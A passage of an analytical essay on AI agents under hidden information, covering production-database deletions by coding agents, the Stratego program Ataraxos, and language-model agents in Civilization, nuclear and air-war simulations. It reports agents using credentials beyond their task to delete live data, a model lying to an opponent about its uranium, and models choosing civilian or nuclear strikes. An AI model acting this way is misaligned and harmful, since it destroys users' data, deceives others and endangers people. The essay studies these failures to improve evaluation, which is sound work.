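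The freeze had not stopped the agent's commands from reaching live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, which would have confined the deletion to test data. It also promised a mode in which the agent can only plan.

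The second case involves Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In February 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report of a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. According to that report, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, "not AI", and that the event affected one cost-tracking service in one region. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

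The two explanations are compatible, because excessive permissions made the deletion possible but do not explain why it was chosen. Amazon's statement does not describe what Kiro could see. If the newspaper's account is right, Kiro apparently assumed that rebuilding the environment was an acceptable way to change it. Recreating an environment may restore its contents, but it cannot undo the hours users spent without service. Narrower permissions would have blocked the action, and Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems.

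The third case is much like the storage example. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent in the program Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that the agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It found an access token on the user's machine and sent a single command to the cloud provider, Railway, to delete a volume. The agent later said that it had acted on unverified assumptions. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported the founder's account that rental companies could not find records for customers arriving to collect cars.

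Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's version of events. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project. Deletions made through Railway's website could be reversed for 48 hours, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted data immediately. The command also made the volume's backups appear unavailable. Railway recovered the database, although early reports had described lasting data loss, and Tom's Hardware confirmed that PocketOS got its data back.

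A narrower token would have kept the agent away from the live volume, and a delayed deletion would have let PocketOS reverse the mistake itself. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface too, and it also delays deleting backups. A backup gives little protection if the same command can delete it. A law professor fared better when his agent deleted a year of lecture notes in 2026, because Dropbox, a separate service, had kept earlier versions (NDTV, *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*).

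A 48-hour delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake within 48 hours. The rental companies needed their records every day. But suppose a payroll program reads a volume once every 30 days, and the volume looks idle the rest of the time. If an agent deletes it on a random day, there is about a 7% chance that the payroll program will run and fail before the delay expires. To protect such a volume, the storage system would have to keep deleted data for at least 30 days.

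## Strategy games and the programs built to win them

Testers can play a strategy game thousands of times to measure how likely an outcome is, since losing harms nobody. Investigators of an accident like the one at PocketOS cannot rerun the day to find out how likely the deletion was. Testers also know all the rules of the game, and their software can read the hidden state, so they can compare a program's estimate of that state with the truth. Opponents can also adapt to patterns in a program's play, as the attacker could in the guarding game.

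### What each game tests

Poker and Stratego are turn-based games with hidden cards or pieces. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, write orders for their armies and fleets, and reveal the orders at the same time. StarCraft II players build bases and fight in real time. In Civilization, each player develops an empire over hundreds of turns.

| Game | Hidden information | Simultaneous actions | Durative actions | Chance |
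|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Opponents' cards | No | No | Shuffled cards |
| Stratego | Types of the opponent's pieces | Only when setting up | No | None |
| Diplomacy | Private negotiations (the board is open) | Yes | No | None during play |
| StarCraft II | Whatever a player's own forces cannot see | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| Civilization | Unexplored land, distant units | Only in some multiplayer modes | Yes | Random maps and combat results |

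StarCraft II is nearly deterministic, so playing it well is little evidence that a program can handle chance. Its players are uncertain mainly about what the opponent is doing out of sight.

Civilization comes closest to combining all four difficulties. *Terra Nova* (McInroe, 2025) describes a research version of Civilization V with six players. Terrain stays on a player's map once explored, but rival units and new cities appear only while the player has something close enough to see them. The rest of the map goes out of date, much like the storage agent's quiet readings. A building may take 20 turns, and a technology may take dozens. Players can infer that somebody has discovered a technology, but they cannot see who.

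### Earlier programs

Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* gives a short history of game-playing programs. Libratus beat four leading poker players in 2017. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league for human players of StarCraft II, in 2019. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, reached the top 10% of players in an online league, but its creator called it human-level rather than superhuman. DeepNash, also from DeepMind, reached the top three on the Stratego site Gravon in 2022.

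### How Ataraxos works

In Stratego, two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces on their side of a ten-by-ten board, then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces, and the weaker one leaves the board. If the two are equal, both leave. A player usually wins by capturing the other's Flag.

A Stratego player can set up the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible two-card hands in Texas hold'em. The best poker programs used methods whose computing needs grow with the number of hidden possibilities, so they could not handle Stratego. Hidden information also makes it hard to value a single move. Attacking with a weak piece works as a bluff only if the player often attacks with strong ones, so the move's value depends on what the player would have done with other pieces.

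*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which addresses these problems with three neural networks and a search. The preprint came out in November 2025, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

Ataraxos learned from self-play, without human games. A setup network fills the 40 starting squares one at a time, taking into account the pieces it has already placed. A move network then plays both sides. The results train both networks, so each adapts to the other.

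Self-play with hidden information can cycle through strategies without making progress, because a strategy that beats the previous one may have a new weakness. To reduce this cycling, the researchers penalised the networks for straying too far from random play and limited how much each round of training could change them. They started with a strong penalty and large changes, then gradually reduced both. When they reduced the penalty too quickly, play improved fast at first but lost variety, which often made it easy to exploit.

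The third network estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. The researchers trained this belief network on games between finished copies of the program, where the identity of every piece was recorded. It predicts one piece at a time, and each prediction depends on the earlier ones. For example, each side has only one Marshal, so predicting that one piece is the Marshal should rule it out for the others. The program can draw samples from these predictions instead of listing a probability for each of the 10³³ arrangements.

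To choose a move, Ataraxos runs a search:

1. The belief network generates possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, producing likely ones more often.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays the game forward from these arrangements for up to 40 moves, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. The program averages the move network's predictions of the result at the positions it reaches. This average is the candidate's estimated value, q(a).
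4. The program raises the probability of moves with high estimated values.
5. It picks a move at random using the new probabilities.

Step 4 is one more round of the training method, applied only to the current decision. The new probability of move a is proportional to

[ π(a)^β × u(a)^α × exp(q(a)) ]^(1 ÷ (α + β))

Here π(a) is the move network's probability for the move and u(a) is its probability under near-random play. The match version used β = 0.02 and α = 0.002. If two moves are equally likely under both distributions, the one with an estimated value 0.02 higher is about 2.5 times as likely to be chosen. A larger β keeps the choice closer to the move network's probabilities.

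Sokota and colleagues used Elo ratings to measure how much each part of the search contributed. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead predicts a score of about 64%.

| Version | Elo rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone, no search | 2,095 | 2,091–2,100 |
| Full search | 2,218 | 2,177–2,266 |
| Smaller search, 10 moves deep | 2,169 | 2,153–2,186 |
| Full search, beliefs that assume random play by the opponent | 2,148 | 2,108–2,188 |
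| Full search with β = 0 | 1,733 | 1,701–1,761 |

The learned beliefs seem to help, although the intervals with and without them overlap slightly. In the last row, where nothing held the search close to the move network, the search played far worse than the network did without searching. The simulated opponent in step 2 is the move network, so an unrestrained search finds moves that exploit that network's quirks but fail against other opponents. A storage agent that planned by simulating other programs could make the same mistake.

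### The match and the missing comparison

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a Dutch player with four world championships who had spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. The program won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The games took place over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could prepare between games and keep exploiting any weakness he found. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

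Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match against DeepNash and offered to build the software, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The table therefore compares the two programs indirectly.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Hardware and time | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100 chips for a week, then 4 for four days |
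| Estimated price of one training run | $3 million–$4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Games at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

The price for DeepNash is based on one developer's memory of how long the training took. Both prices are for a single run at 2025 rates and exclude salaries and earlier experiments. Even so, the gap is too wide for errors in these estimates to change which program cost more. Ataraxos also had better playing results, since DeepNash lost to Niemeijer in 2023, but the two programs faced different sets of opponents at the championships.

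### Win rates, weak opponents and luck

Counting each draw as half a win, Ataraxos scored 85% against Niemeijer. The games were not independent, because Niemeijer was studying the program as he played. If they had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 72% to 98%, and the probability of a player winning at least 15 of 16 decisive games against an equal opponent would be below 0.00026.

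A win rate also depends on the opponents. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 counted games on Gravon, or 84%, almost the same figure. But Sokota and colleagues point out that most of the site's players had left by then. DeepNash's opponents also did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos beat five older Stratego programs in 97 to 99 of 100 games each, so those programs are too weak to be a useful test.

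Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses to the best possible opponent, so the result doesn't depend on which opponent a tester chooses. Stratego's game tree, with about 10⁵³⁵ positions, is far too large for this calculation. A tester can instead freeze the program's strategy and let a strong opponent look for weaknesses. If the opponent learns to win on average, the strategy is exploitable, but failure to find a weakness is much weaker evidence that it has none. Niemeijer had 20 games to look for one, and another opponent might still succeed.

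In poker, luck can hide a difference in skill for a long time. Suppose a program wins an average of 0.05 chips per hand, with a standard deviation of 10 chips. Reducing the 95% margin of error to 0.05 chips takes (1.96 × 10 ÷ 0.05)², or about 154,000 hands. A scoring method that cut the standard deviation to a third would need about 17,000.

Testers can do this by subtracting the luck from a player's score. Suppose Anna and her opponent have each put 100 chips into the pot, one card is still to come, and Anna has an 80% chance of winning. Her average gain is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100, or 60 chips. If she loses 100, that is 160 below her average, so the tester adds 160 to her score. If she wins 100, the tester subtracts 40, so her adjusted score is 60 either way.

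AIVAT, a method for scoring poker programs, corrects for the luck of the cards and for the random choices of any player whose strategy the tester knows. These corrections average zero, so they favour neither player. They rely on estimates of what each position is worth, and a poor estimate removes less of the luck but does not bias the score. Players can also replay the same deal with their roles swapped. Sokota and colleagues did this for dou dizhu, a Chinese card game, using 10,000 deals for each comparison between Ataraxos and an earlier program.

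### Scoring each decision

Because a bad decision can still win a hand, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) score every decision separately in *Instrumenting Failure*. They use five games small enough for a computer to find a near-exact equilibrium, including two simple forms of poker and a version of Liar's Dice. At each decision, they ask a language model for its action, then ask it separately to estimate the opponent's hidden state.

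They compare the stated belief p with the belief q that Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy:

distance = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|

The distance is 0 when the beliefs are identical and 1 when they give probability to entirely different outcomes. For example, a storage agent that puts the probability of "live" at 10% when the correct figure is 2.7% has a distance of 0.073. Kingston and colleagues also check whether the action is a best response to the model's stated belief. The two checks can distinguish a wrong belief from a poor choice of action, which a win rate cannot do.

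They tested three fairly small language models. Without memory of earlier hands, the models' stated beliefs had average distances between 0.25 and 0.29. The models chose a best response to their own stated belief 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% by chance. In 10 of 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium strategy varied its action, the model's action never changed with the situation. Such a model could still win often against a weak opponent.

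The method's reference belief is exactly right only against an opponent that plays the equilibrium, and only one of the four opponents did. Departing from equilibrium can also be good play, as when the defender in the guarding game faces an attacker who always goes to A. The method needs a computable equilibrium, so nobody can apply it to full Stratego.

Checking individual moves is useful even in games where nothing is hidden. *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (Queen Mary University of London, 2026) describes a study of Nim, a matchstick game in which the correct move is known for every position. The researchers concluded that learning patterns is not enough to master the game.

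### From winning to safety

Sokota and colleagues argue that their methods bring practical AI within reach for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". They have evidence that the methods work beyond Stratego. A program they built with the same design for Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. Another set records in the cooperative card game Hanabi, and a third beat the best earlier programs at dou dizhu, where two players team up against a third. dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de IA supera os melhores jogadores de um popular jogo* (2026) reports that the researchers foresee uses in trade negotiations, cybersecurity and military manoeuvres. DeepMind (2022) had presented DeepNash as a step towards systems that can act with limited information about other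 agents and people.

Real problems usually lack fixed rules and a clear winner. The Ataraxos team replies, according to MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now*, that work on any real problem starts with a simplified model of it. That is true, but the result is only as good as the model. Stratego has twelve types of piece, and a program playing it never encounters another. The storage agent's model, however, left out idle volumes whose data must be kept, and no amount of self-play inside that model would have revealed the omission.

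A simulator does not have to match reality in every detail. Ataraxos trained under a rule that declares a draw after 100 moves without a battle. The match allowed 200, but the researchers found that training with 100 worked better. They could measure the effect of this difference only because they knew about it.

Ataraxos's training also depended on being able to lose without doing harm, over 163 million games. An agent working on live storage cannot make that many mistakes, so it has to learn in a simulator or from much less experience.

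Setting the right objective is also difficult, even in a game. McInroe's Civilization environment rewards players for actions such as growing cities and building wonders, and he notes that an agent could maximise this reward without meeting any of the game's four victory conditions. In Stratego the objective is simple, but a win with one piece left counts the same as a win with thirty. A score that ignores losses in this way would be dangerous for the storage agent. Out of 1,000 volumes, the agent frees 740 on average if it deletes after one quiet reading and 650 if it waits for two. A leaderboard that counted freed volumes would rank the one-reading plan first, even though that plan deletes ten times as many live volumes.

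Scoring only wins and losses also rewards gambling when behind. A player with a 10% chance of winning should accept a gamble that wins 20% of the time and otherwise loses at once, because a crushing defeat counts the same as a narrow one. An agent about to miss a deadline should not reason this way if the gamble might destroy data. Human players consider some of Ataraxos's gambles arrogant and some of its bluffs far too risky, though these may be good decisions in Stratego. Gabriele Farina, one of its developers, told reporters that a person may panic when a valuable piece is exposed, while the program does not overreact or give away its secrets (Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026)). Dutchcowboys' *AI kan nu inschatten wat jij op je Stratego-bord hebt staan* notes that Ataraxos cannot explain why it plays as it does, which makes it harder to tell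 a well-judged gamble from a careless one.

A designer could train a program with a score that subtracts points for particular kinds of damage. If those penalties fall on one player without benefiting the other, the game is no longer zero-sum, and an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a limit on the player's losses.

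## Language-model agents in strategy games

Unlike Ataraxos, a language-model agent usually has not been trained on the game it plays. It plays through text, tool calls and notes, just as it would manage storage. Its behaviour in a long game may therefore be closer to its behaviour at work than a specialised program's play would be.

### Civilization VI through 76 tools

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) connects language models to Civilization VI through 76 tools, using a common standard for linking models to software. Some tools report on the game, and others move units, run cities or conduct diplomacy. The agent plays against the game's built-in opponents for up to about 300 turns and makes thousands of tool calls.

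A person playing Civilization sees the map, units and warnings on the screen all at once. A language-model agent receives only the information it requests through tools. The overview tool returns a few lines of text, including the agent's income and a ranking of the players by score. To learn whether a rival is close to winning, the agent has to call a different tool. Fixed code writes these reports, so the same query in the same position gets the same answer. The researchers can then tell from the log whether an agent lacked a fact because the game did not reveal it or because the agent did not request it.

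The analysis covers 23 games that ran to the end under the same instructions and left complete logs. The agents won three, all through science and all on the easier of two maps. The table also shows how many defeats an agent could have seen coming at least 20 turns ahead, and in how many of those it never checked victory progress during the last 20 turns.

| Model | Games | Wins | Detectable defeats | No check in last 20 turns | Commitment score after ten turns |
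|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 63.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |

Andrews and colleagues decline to rank the models based on these results. If all four models were equally good, differences in wins at least this large would arise about half the time.

### Checks the agents did not make

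The proactive monitoring rate measures how much of its effort an agent spends on the wider state of the game:

monitoring rate = strategic monitoring calls ÷ all calls except infrastructure calls

Monitoring calls include checks on diplomacy and on each player's progress towards victory. Infrastructure calls only run the game, for example by ending a turn. The rate was between 0.96% and 2.13% for every model.

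These percentages are low partly because the instructions recommended few checks. They called for three every 20 turns, covering diplomacy, victory progress and the spread of religions. Over 300 turns that makes 45 calls, or about 1% of a game with 4,000 calls. The time between checks is more informative. The agents checked victory progress once every 30 to 75 turns instead of every 20, although their instructions included the warning "You only know what you explicitly query."

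In 8 of the 20 detectable defeats, the agent made no such check in the last 20 turns. Long gaps between checks could explain this on their own. An agent that checks every 30 turns has a 67% chance of checking in any 20-turn period, and one that checks every 75 turns has a 27% chance. At those rates, the agent would miss between 33% and 73% of the warnings, and it missed 40%. The agent also did not check more often towards the end of the game, when a rival's victory was most likely to be near.

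The agents did check in the other 12 defeats and still lost, so Andrews and colleagues do not claim that more checking would have won games. A warning 20 turns before the end may also come too late, since a new building can take that long to finish. They suggest scheduled queries, or an interface that displays urgent facts without being asked, but they tested neither.

Liam Wilkinson, who built the tools, describes an extreme case in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026). His agent dominated trade and was close to a diplomatic victory, but for about a hundred turns it did not notice French culture spreading across the map. When it finally noticed, none of its peaceful countermeasures worked. The agent built two nuclear devices and destroyed the French city of Toulouse, but France still won, by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block. A single game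 picked for a blog post does not show how often this happens. It illustrates how a missed check can lead to harm, because an agent that discovers a problem late may have only drastic options left.

### Plans the agents did not carry out

Each turn, the agent also wrote a diary entry that included concrete plans for the next five to ten turns. The researchers used these entries to calculate what they call the reflection-action gap. Despite the name, a higher score means better follow-through:

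score after K turns = (commitments carried out + ½ × commitments partly carried out) ÷ all commitments

An agent's score is the percentage of its commitments that it completes, with partly completed commitments counting as half. After ten turns, the models scored between 48.2% and 65.8%. Agents kept some commitments late, and the combined score rose from 40.8% after five turns to 57.7% after ten and 63.4% after twenty. But after twenty turns, the agents had still done nothing about 27.5% of their commitments. One agent failed to keep its commitment to "Check victory progress".

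The evidence is 142 commitments from 27 diary entries, which the researchers did not select at random. A language model extracted and labelled the commitments. Its labels matched a human reader's on 92 of 100, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the result.

More seriously, the score cannot distinguish poor follow-through from sensible replanning. Suppose the storage agent writes that it will delete a volume tomorrow, then gets a reading that the volume is busy and leaves it alone. The agent has acted correctly, but the score would count this as a broken commitment. An agent that carried out every plan regardless of new information would score 100%. To tell replanning from poor follow-through, a tester would have to record what the agent learned between making the plan and dropping it.

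### A hidden opponent

Unlike CivBench, where the opponents are the game's own programs, *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) had 15 language models play one another in 54 matches on a small board. Each player sees only the area near its own units and buildings. A model may take up to three actions a turn and send its opponent a message. It can win by destroying the enemy base with tanks or by using a nuclear bomb, which requires a working silo, enough uranium and an earlier sighting of the enemy base. Players act alternately, but bombs land only at the end of the turn, so each player can launch without knowing that the other has done so, and both lose if both launch.

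Ricci changed the rules while collecting the matches. In the early versions, tanks had to do twice as much damage to destroy a base.

| How the match ended | All 54 matches | 36 matches under the later rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | 46 (85%) | 28 (78%) |
| Tanks destroyed the base | 4 (7%) | 4 (11%) |
| One side accepted an ultimatum | 3 (6%) | 3 (8%) |
| Both sides agreed to peace | 1 (2%) | 1 (3%) |

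Tank victories took 12.3 turns on average and nuclear victories took 18.9, and Ricci suggests that models attempt tank attacks too rarely. The four tank victories are weak evidence for this, because a match in which a tank attack failed could still end with a bomb and be counted as a nuclear victory. No match ended in mutual destruction, which Ricci attributes mainly to the secrecy of launches, since a player who does not know a bomb is coming has no prompt to retaliate.

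The game discards illegal actions, which made up 5.6% of all actions. About 58% of them involved a square the player could not see, a unit it did not have or an enemy that was not there. Ricci therefore treats the rate of illegal actions as a measure of how well a model keeps track of a hidden situation. This is plausible but incomplete. The model receives a new description of what it can see every turn, so an illegal action may instead result from misreading that description or forgetting the rule about unseen squares. The rate also leaves out legal actions based on wrong beliefs. Gemini Pro 3.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.1%, and won two of its five matches. Across the 15 models, those with fewer illegal actions tended to score more points, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance.

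The messages also add uncertainty, because an opponent can lie. In the only match that ended in peace, DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium, the number needed for a bomb, when it had 24. GLM 5.2, which had only 11, believed the threat and accepted a draw. To update its belief correctly, a player has to consider how likely an opponent without enough uranium would be to send the same message.

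Models also said little about their most important preparations. When a model built a silo, its message mentioned anything nuclear 14% of the time, but it announced new tanks 41% of the time. Ricci finds this consistent with concealment but does not rule out forgetfulness, since messages were optional. The figures come from a keyword search, which will have missed indirect hints.

### Strikes on civilian targets

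Using a nuclear bomb is an ordinary way to win Age of LLM and breaks no rule. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested whether models would choose actions that the laws of war forbid. Six fictional nations, all run by the same model, play through 14 days of an air war that begins with a surprise attack. Each day, the nations simultaneously choose up to three actions each, plus any number of messages, and they learn the effects the next day. The simulation has no random accidents.

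The 30 available actions range from peace talks to air strikes. Five strikes hit military targets and five hit dual-use ones, such as ports and power stations, which may be lawful targets, depending on the circumstances. The other five hit civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Deliberately attacking these breaches the principle of distinction, which requires armed forces to tell civilians from combatants. The list of actions given to the models described the harm. For example, the entry for the refugee-camp strike included a warning of "extensive civilian harm".

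Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

| Measure | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any civilian strike | 66.7% | About 33% | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Days 1–4 with a civilian strike | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Days 10–14 with a civilian strike | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

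Every model made about five civilian strikes per affected run (the second row divided by the first). The models therefore seem to have differed more in how often a run had any civilian strikes than in how many it had once they began. One possible reason is that every agent receives the history of earlier actions, so one nation's strike may prompt the others to retaliate or may make further strikes seem normal. The experiment did not test this, but the rise over time is consistent with it. Gemini-2.5 made no civilian strikes in the first four days, so a test that stopped then would have missed its later ones.

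Drinkall also estimated how many civilians each strike would kill. The average for strikes on dual-use and civilian targets rose from 16.5 deaths in the early days to 27.7 in the late ones. The estimates are useful only for comparison, because each is based on three especially deadly real attacks on a similar target. The paper also lists the civilian targets inconsistently, with a commercial airport in one place and a school in another.

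### Simulated nuclear crises

In Drinkall's simulation, an agent could commit a civilian strike only by choosing one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash to simulate crises in which accidents could lead to actions an agent had not chosen. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

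In Payne's game, two models lead rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both assess the situation, predict the other's next action, announce an intention and choose an action, which may differ from the announcement. They choose simultaneously. The 30 options run from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne numbers them for analysis, but the models see only descriptions. With a small probability, the software replaces a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the model that made the choice learns that it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games.

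No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

Payne's figure of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games probably overstates how often nuclear weapons were used, because it counts every action at level 450 or above, and some of the higher levels are only threats. Level 850, for instance, is a threat of strategic nuclear attack, and Claude described it in one game as stopping short of nuclear use.

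GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In games without a deadline, it lost all four against other models and reached level 450 in only one of six appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and reached that level in all eight. Opponents that had come to predict restraint were unprepared. Payne concludes that safety evaluations should vary the time pressure. But the games with deadlines also used different crisis stories from the games without them, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

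Full nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the other two cases, which involved GPT-5.2. The main text repeatedly attributes both to accidents that raised GPT-5.2's choices from levels 725 and 950 to the maximum of 1,000, but according to three footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war. If the main text is right, GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war but twice chose actions that an accident could escalate to it.

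### Whether conduct in a game predicts conduct in earnest

Destroying a city in Civilization is no reason to distrust a person at work, and a language model might likewise play a ruthless leader because the game calls for one. Drinkall writes that the experiment does not seek to predict behaviour in a real conflict, but considers it plausible that the risks would persist in models retrained for military use. Payne studies simulated crises partly because the models' conduct may matter for AI safety more generally.

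The prompts are one reason for doubt. Half of the actions available to the models in Drinkall's study were strikes, and he acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression. Ricci recommended early scouting and pushing tanks into enemy territory in the instructions, and the models built many tanks and scouts. In Payne's games, one leader's profile called for unpredictability, and several statements he cites as evidence of Gemini's erratic personality closely follow that profile. When Claude played that leader, it also described its own reputation as unpredictable. Later in that game, played against a copy of itself, Claude justified an escalation by quoting a line from the scenario about an opportunity that might not come again.

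Models' training data also includes many stories about nuclear crises. Payne notes that some of it is Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and a model may continue such a plot because it was trained on similar ones. Drinkall cites a hypothesis by Emery (2021) that abstract computer wargames also lead people to escalate more, because they hide the human cost.

The models also had good reason to think nothing real was at stake. Drinkall's prompt referred to "simulated resources" and other AI-controlled nations, though it also included an instruction to treat decisions as if lives depended on them. A model may follow that instruction and still choose differently than it would if it believed the stakes were real.

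The main counterargument is that some patterns persist when the setting changes. Moving Drinkall's war between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East made no measurable difference to the number of civilian strikes, while changing the model did. Payne found parallels with an earlier study of almost 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which Google's models were ruthless, OpenAI's cooperative and Anthropic's flexible. But the regions differed only in name, and GPT-5.2's change under deadlines shows that behaviour that seems stable can depend on the scenario. Payne also cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found that models in a simulated US–China crisis were more aggressive than national-security experts and highly sensitive to how the crisis was framed.

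Role-play is a much weaker explanation for the missed checks in CivBench. Playing a Civilization leader doesn't require ignoring a rival's progress, and ignoring it works against the agent's own goal. Failures to check, or to act on a plan, therefore seem more likely to carry over to other tasks than a willingness to bomb a city. These failures may still depend on the particular tools and instructions.

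Harmful conduct in a game is a reason to test the model further, but how often it happens in the game does not show how often it would happen in real work. Restraint is even less informative if the tester has tried only one framing. For example, someone who saw only GPT-5.2's games without deadlines would have thought it overly cautious.

A more direct test would present the storage agent's choice in three settings, with the same probabilities, losses and tools in each: a fantasy game about demolishing towers that may be occupied, an openly labelled test, and ordinary work in a sealed copy of a company's system. If a model acted on a single quiet reading equally often in all three, its behaviour in the game would have predicted its behaviour in the other two. None of these four studies made this comparison.

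### What to record besides the winner

Each of Payne's games had a winner, including those that reached full nuclear war. The win rates in the table are based on each model's 12 games against the other models. The remaining rows also include both sides of the model's game against itself.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Reached level 450 or above | 86% | 64% | 79% |
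| Reached level 850 or above | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached full nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Claude ranked first in wins and was the only model that never reached full nuclear war, but it also crossed the two lower thresholds most often. To produce a single ranking, a tester has to decide how bad it is to cross each threshold, and should also publish the separate figures so that others can weight them differently.

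A score should also report harm both per action and per run. The six nations in Drinkall's game could together take at most 252 actions per run, excluding messages. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, or 1.4% of that maximum, but two thirds of its runs contained at least one. The day of the first strike also matters, because short tests would miss any that happen late.

Where accidents are possible, testers should record both the action the agent chose and the action that occurred. If GPT-5.2 chose level 725 and the software raised it to 1,000, scoring only the choice would ignore the risk the model took, and scoring only the result would make the score depend on luck. Testers who know the accident rule can calculate the probability that each choice leads to full nuclear war and include it in the score. An agent that kept choosing level 950 would then score badly even if no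 accident happened.

How to correct an agent depends on what it knew. An agent that destroys an occupied building without checking for people needs better monitoring, but one that saw people inside and went ahead needs a different remedy, such as a block on the action. The log should therefore record which facts were available, which ones the agent had queried and how old they were, and what the agent said it believed at each decision.

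To check whether a harmful action helped an agent win, a tester can replay the game from just before that action, substitute a less harmful one and see how often the agent still wins. If it wins as often, the harmful action gave it no advantage. In the same record, the tester should compare what the agent told others with what it did, and note any new information that led it to break a promise.

Scoring must still include the result of the game, or an agent that surrendered on the first turn would score almost perfectly. GPT-5.2 played somewhat like this in games without deadlines, mostly staying below the nuclear threshold and losing territory until it was defeated. Whether it was too restrained depends on how much the territory was worth compared with the risk of nuclear war, which cannot be determined from Payne's rules for deciding the winner.

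## From fixed tests to the open world

A fixed benchmark is a test whose designers set the tasks, tools and scoring in advance. Open-world deployment means use among real people and systems, where conditions can arise that no designer anticipated. A strategy game is an extreme case of a fixed test because its rules never change. In deployment, an update can change what a tool does, and a good score with the old version is then weak evidence of how well the agent will perform with the new one.

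### What can change

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) list four things that can differ between an agent's training and its use: the requests it receives, its tools, the feedback those tools return, and the domain of the task. Other agents can also change their behaviour, and states can arise that the test's model left out.

| What changes | Part of the POMDP affected | Example for the storage agent |
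|---|---|---|
| Requests | Rewards | An owner asks for "the old stuff" to go, without naming any volumes |
| Tools | Actions and transitions | "Delete" used to keep a copy for 48 hours but now erases at once |
| Feedback | Observations | The check returns an empty result when the monitoring service is down |
| Task domain | All of the above | The agent moves from storage volumes to user accounts |
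| Other agents | Transitions | A new deployment program attaches volumes at night |
| Missing states | The list of states | An idle volume holds the only copy of legal records |

Some of these changes are much easier to notice than others. If the storage system renames its "delete" command, the agent gets an error when it tries the old name. If the command keeps its name but stops saving a copy, deletions look the same as before, and nobody notices until an owner asks for data back. A shield built for the old behavior would still allow the command.

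### How one misreading spreads

Lv and colleagues point out that an agent's errors can compound, because each misreading enters the history on which the agent bases all its later choices. This differs from labeling photographs, where misreading one photograph makes only one label wrong.

Suppose an agent misreads something at 1% of its steps. If each misreading spoils only one step, a run of 20 steps contains 0.2 wrong steps on average. If a misreading also spoils every later step, the average is 2.0, and in a run of 40 steps it is 7.2. Doubling the length then multiplies the errors by almost four, so a benchmark of short tasks can make an agent look far more reliable than it would be in long ones. Real agents fall between the two cases, since a later observation may reveal the mistake.

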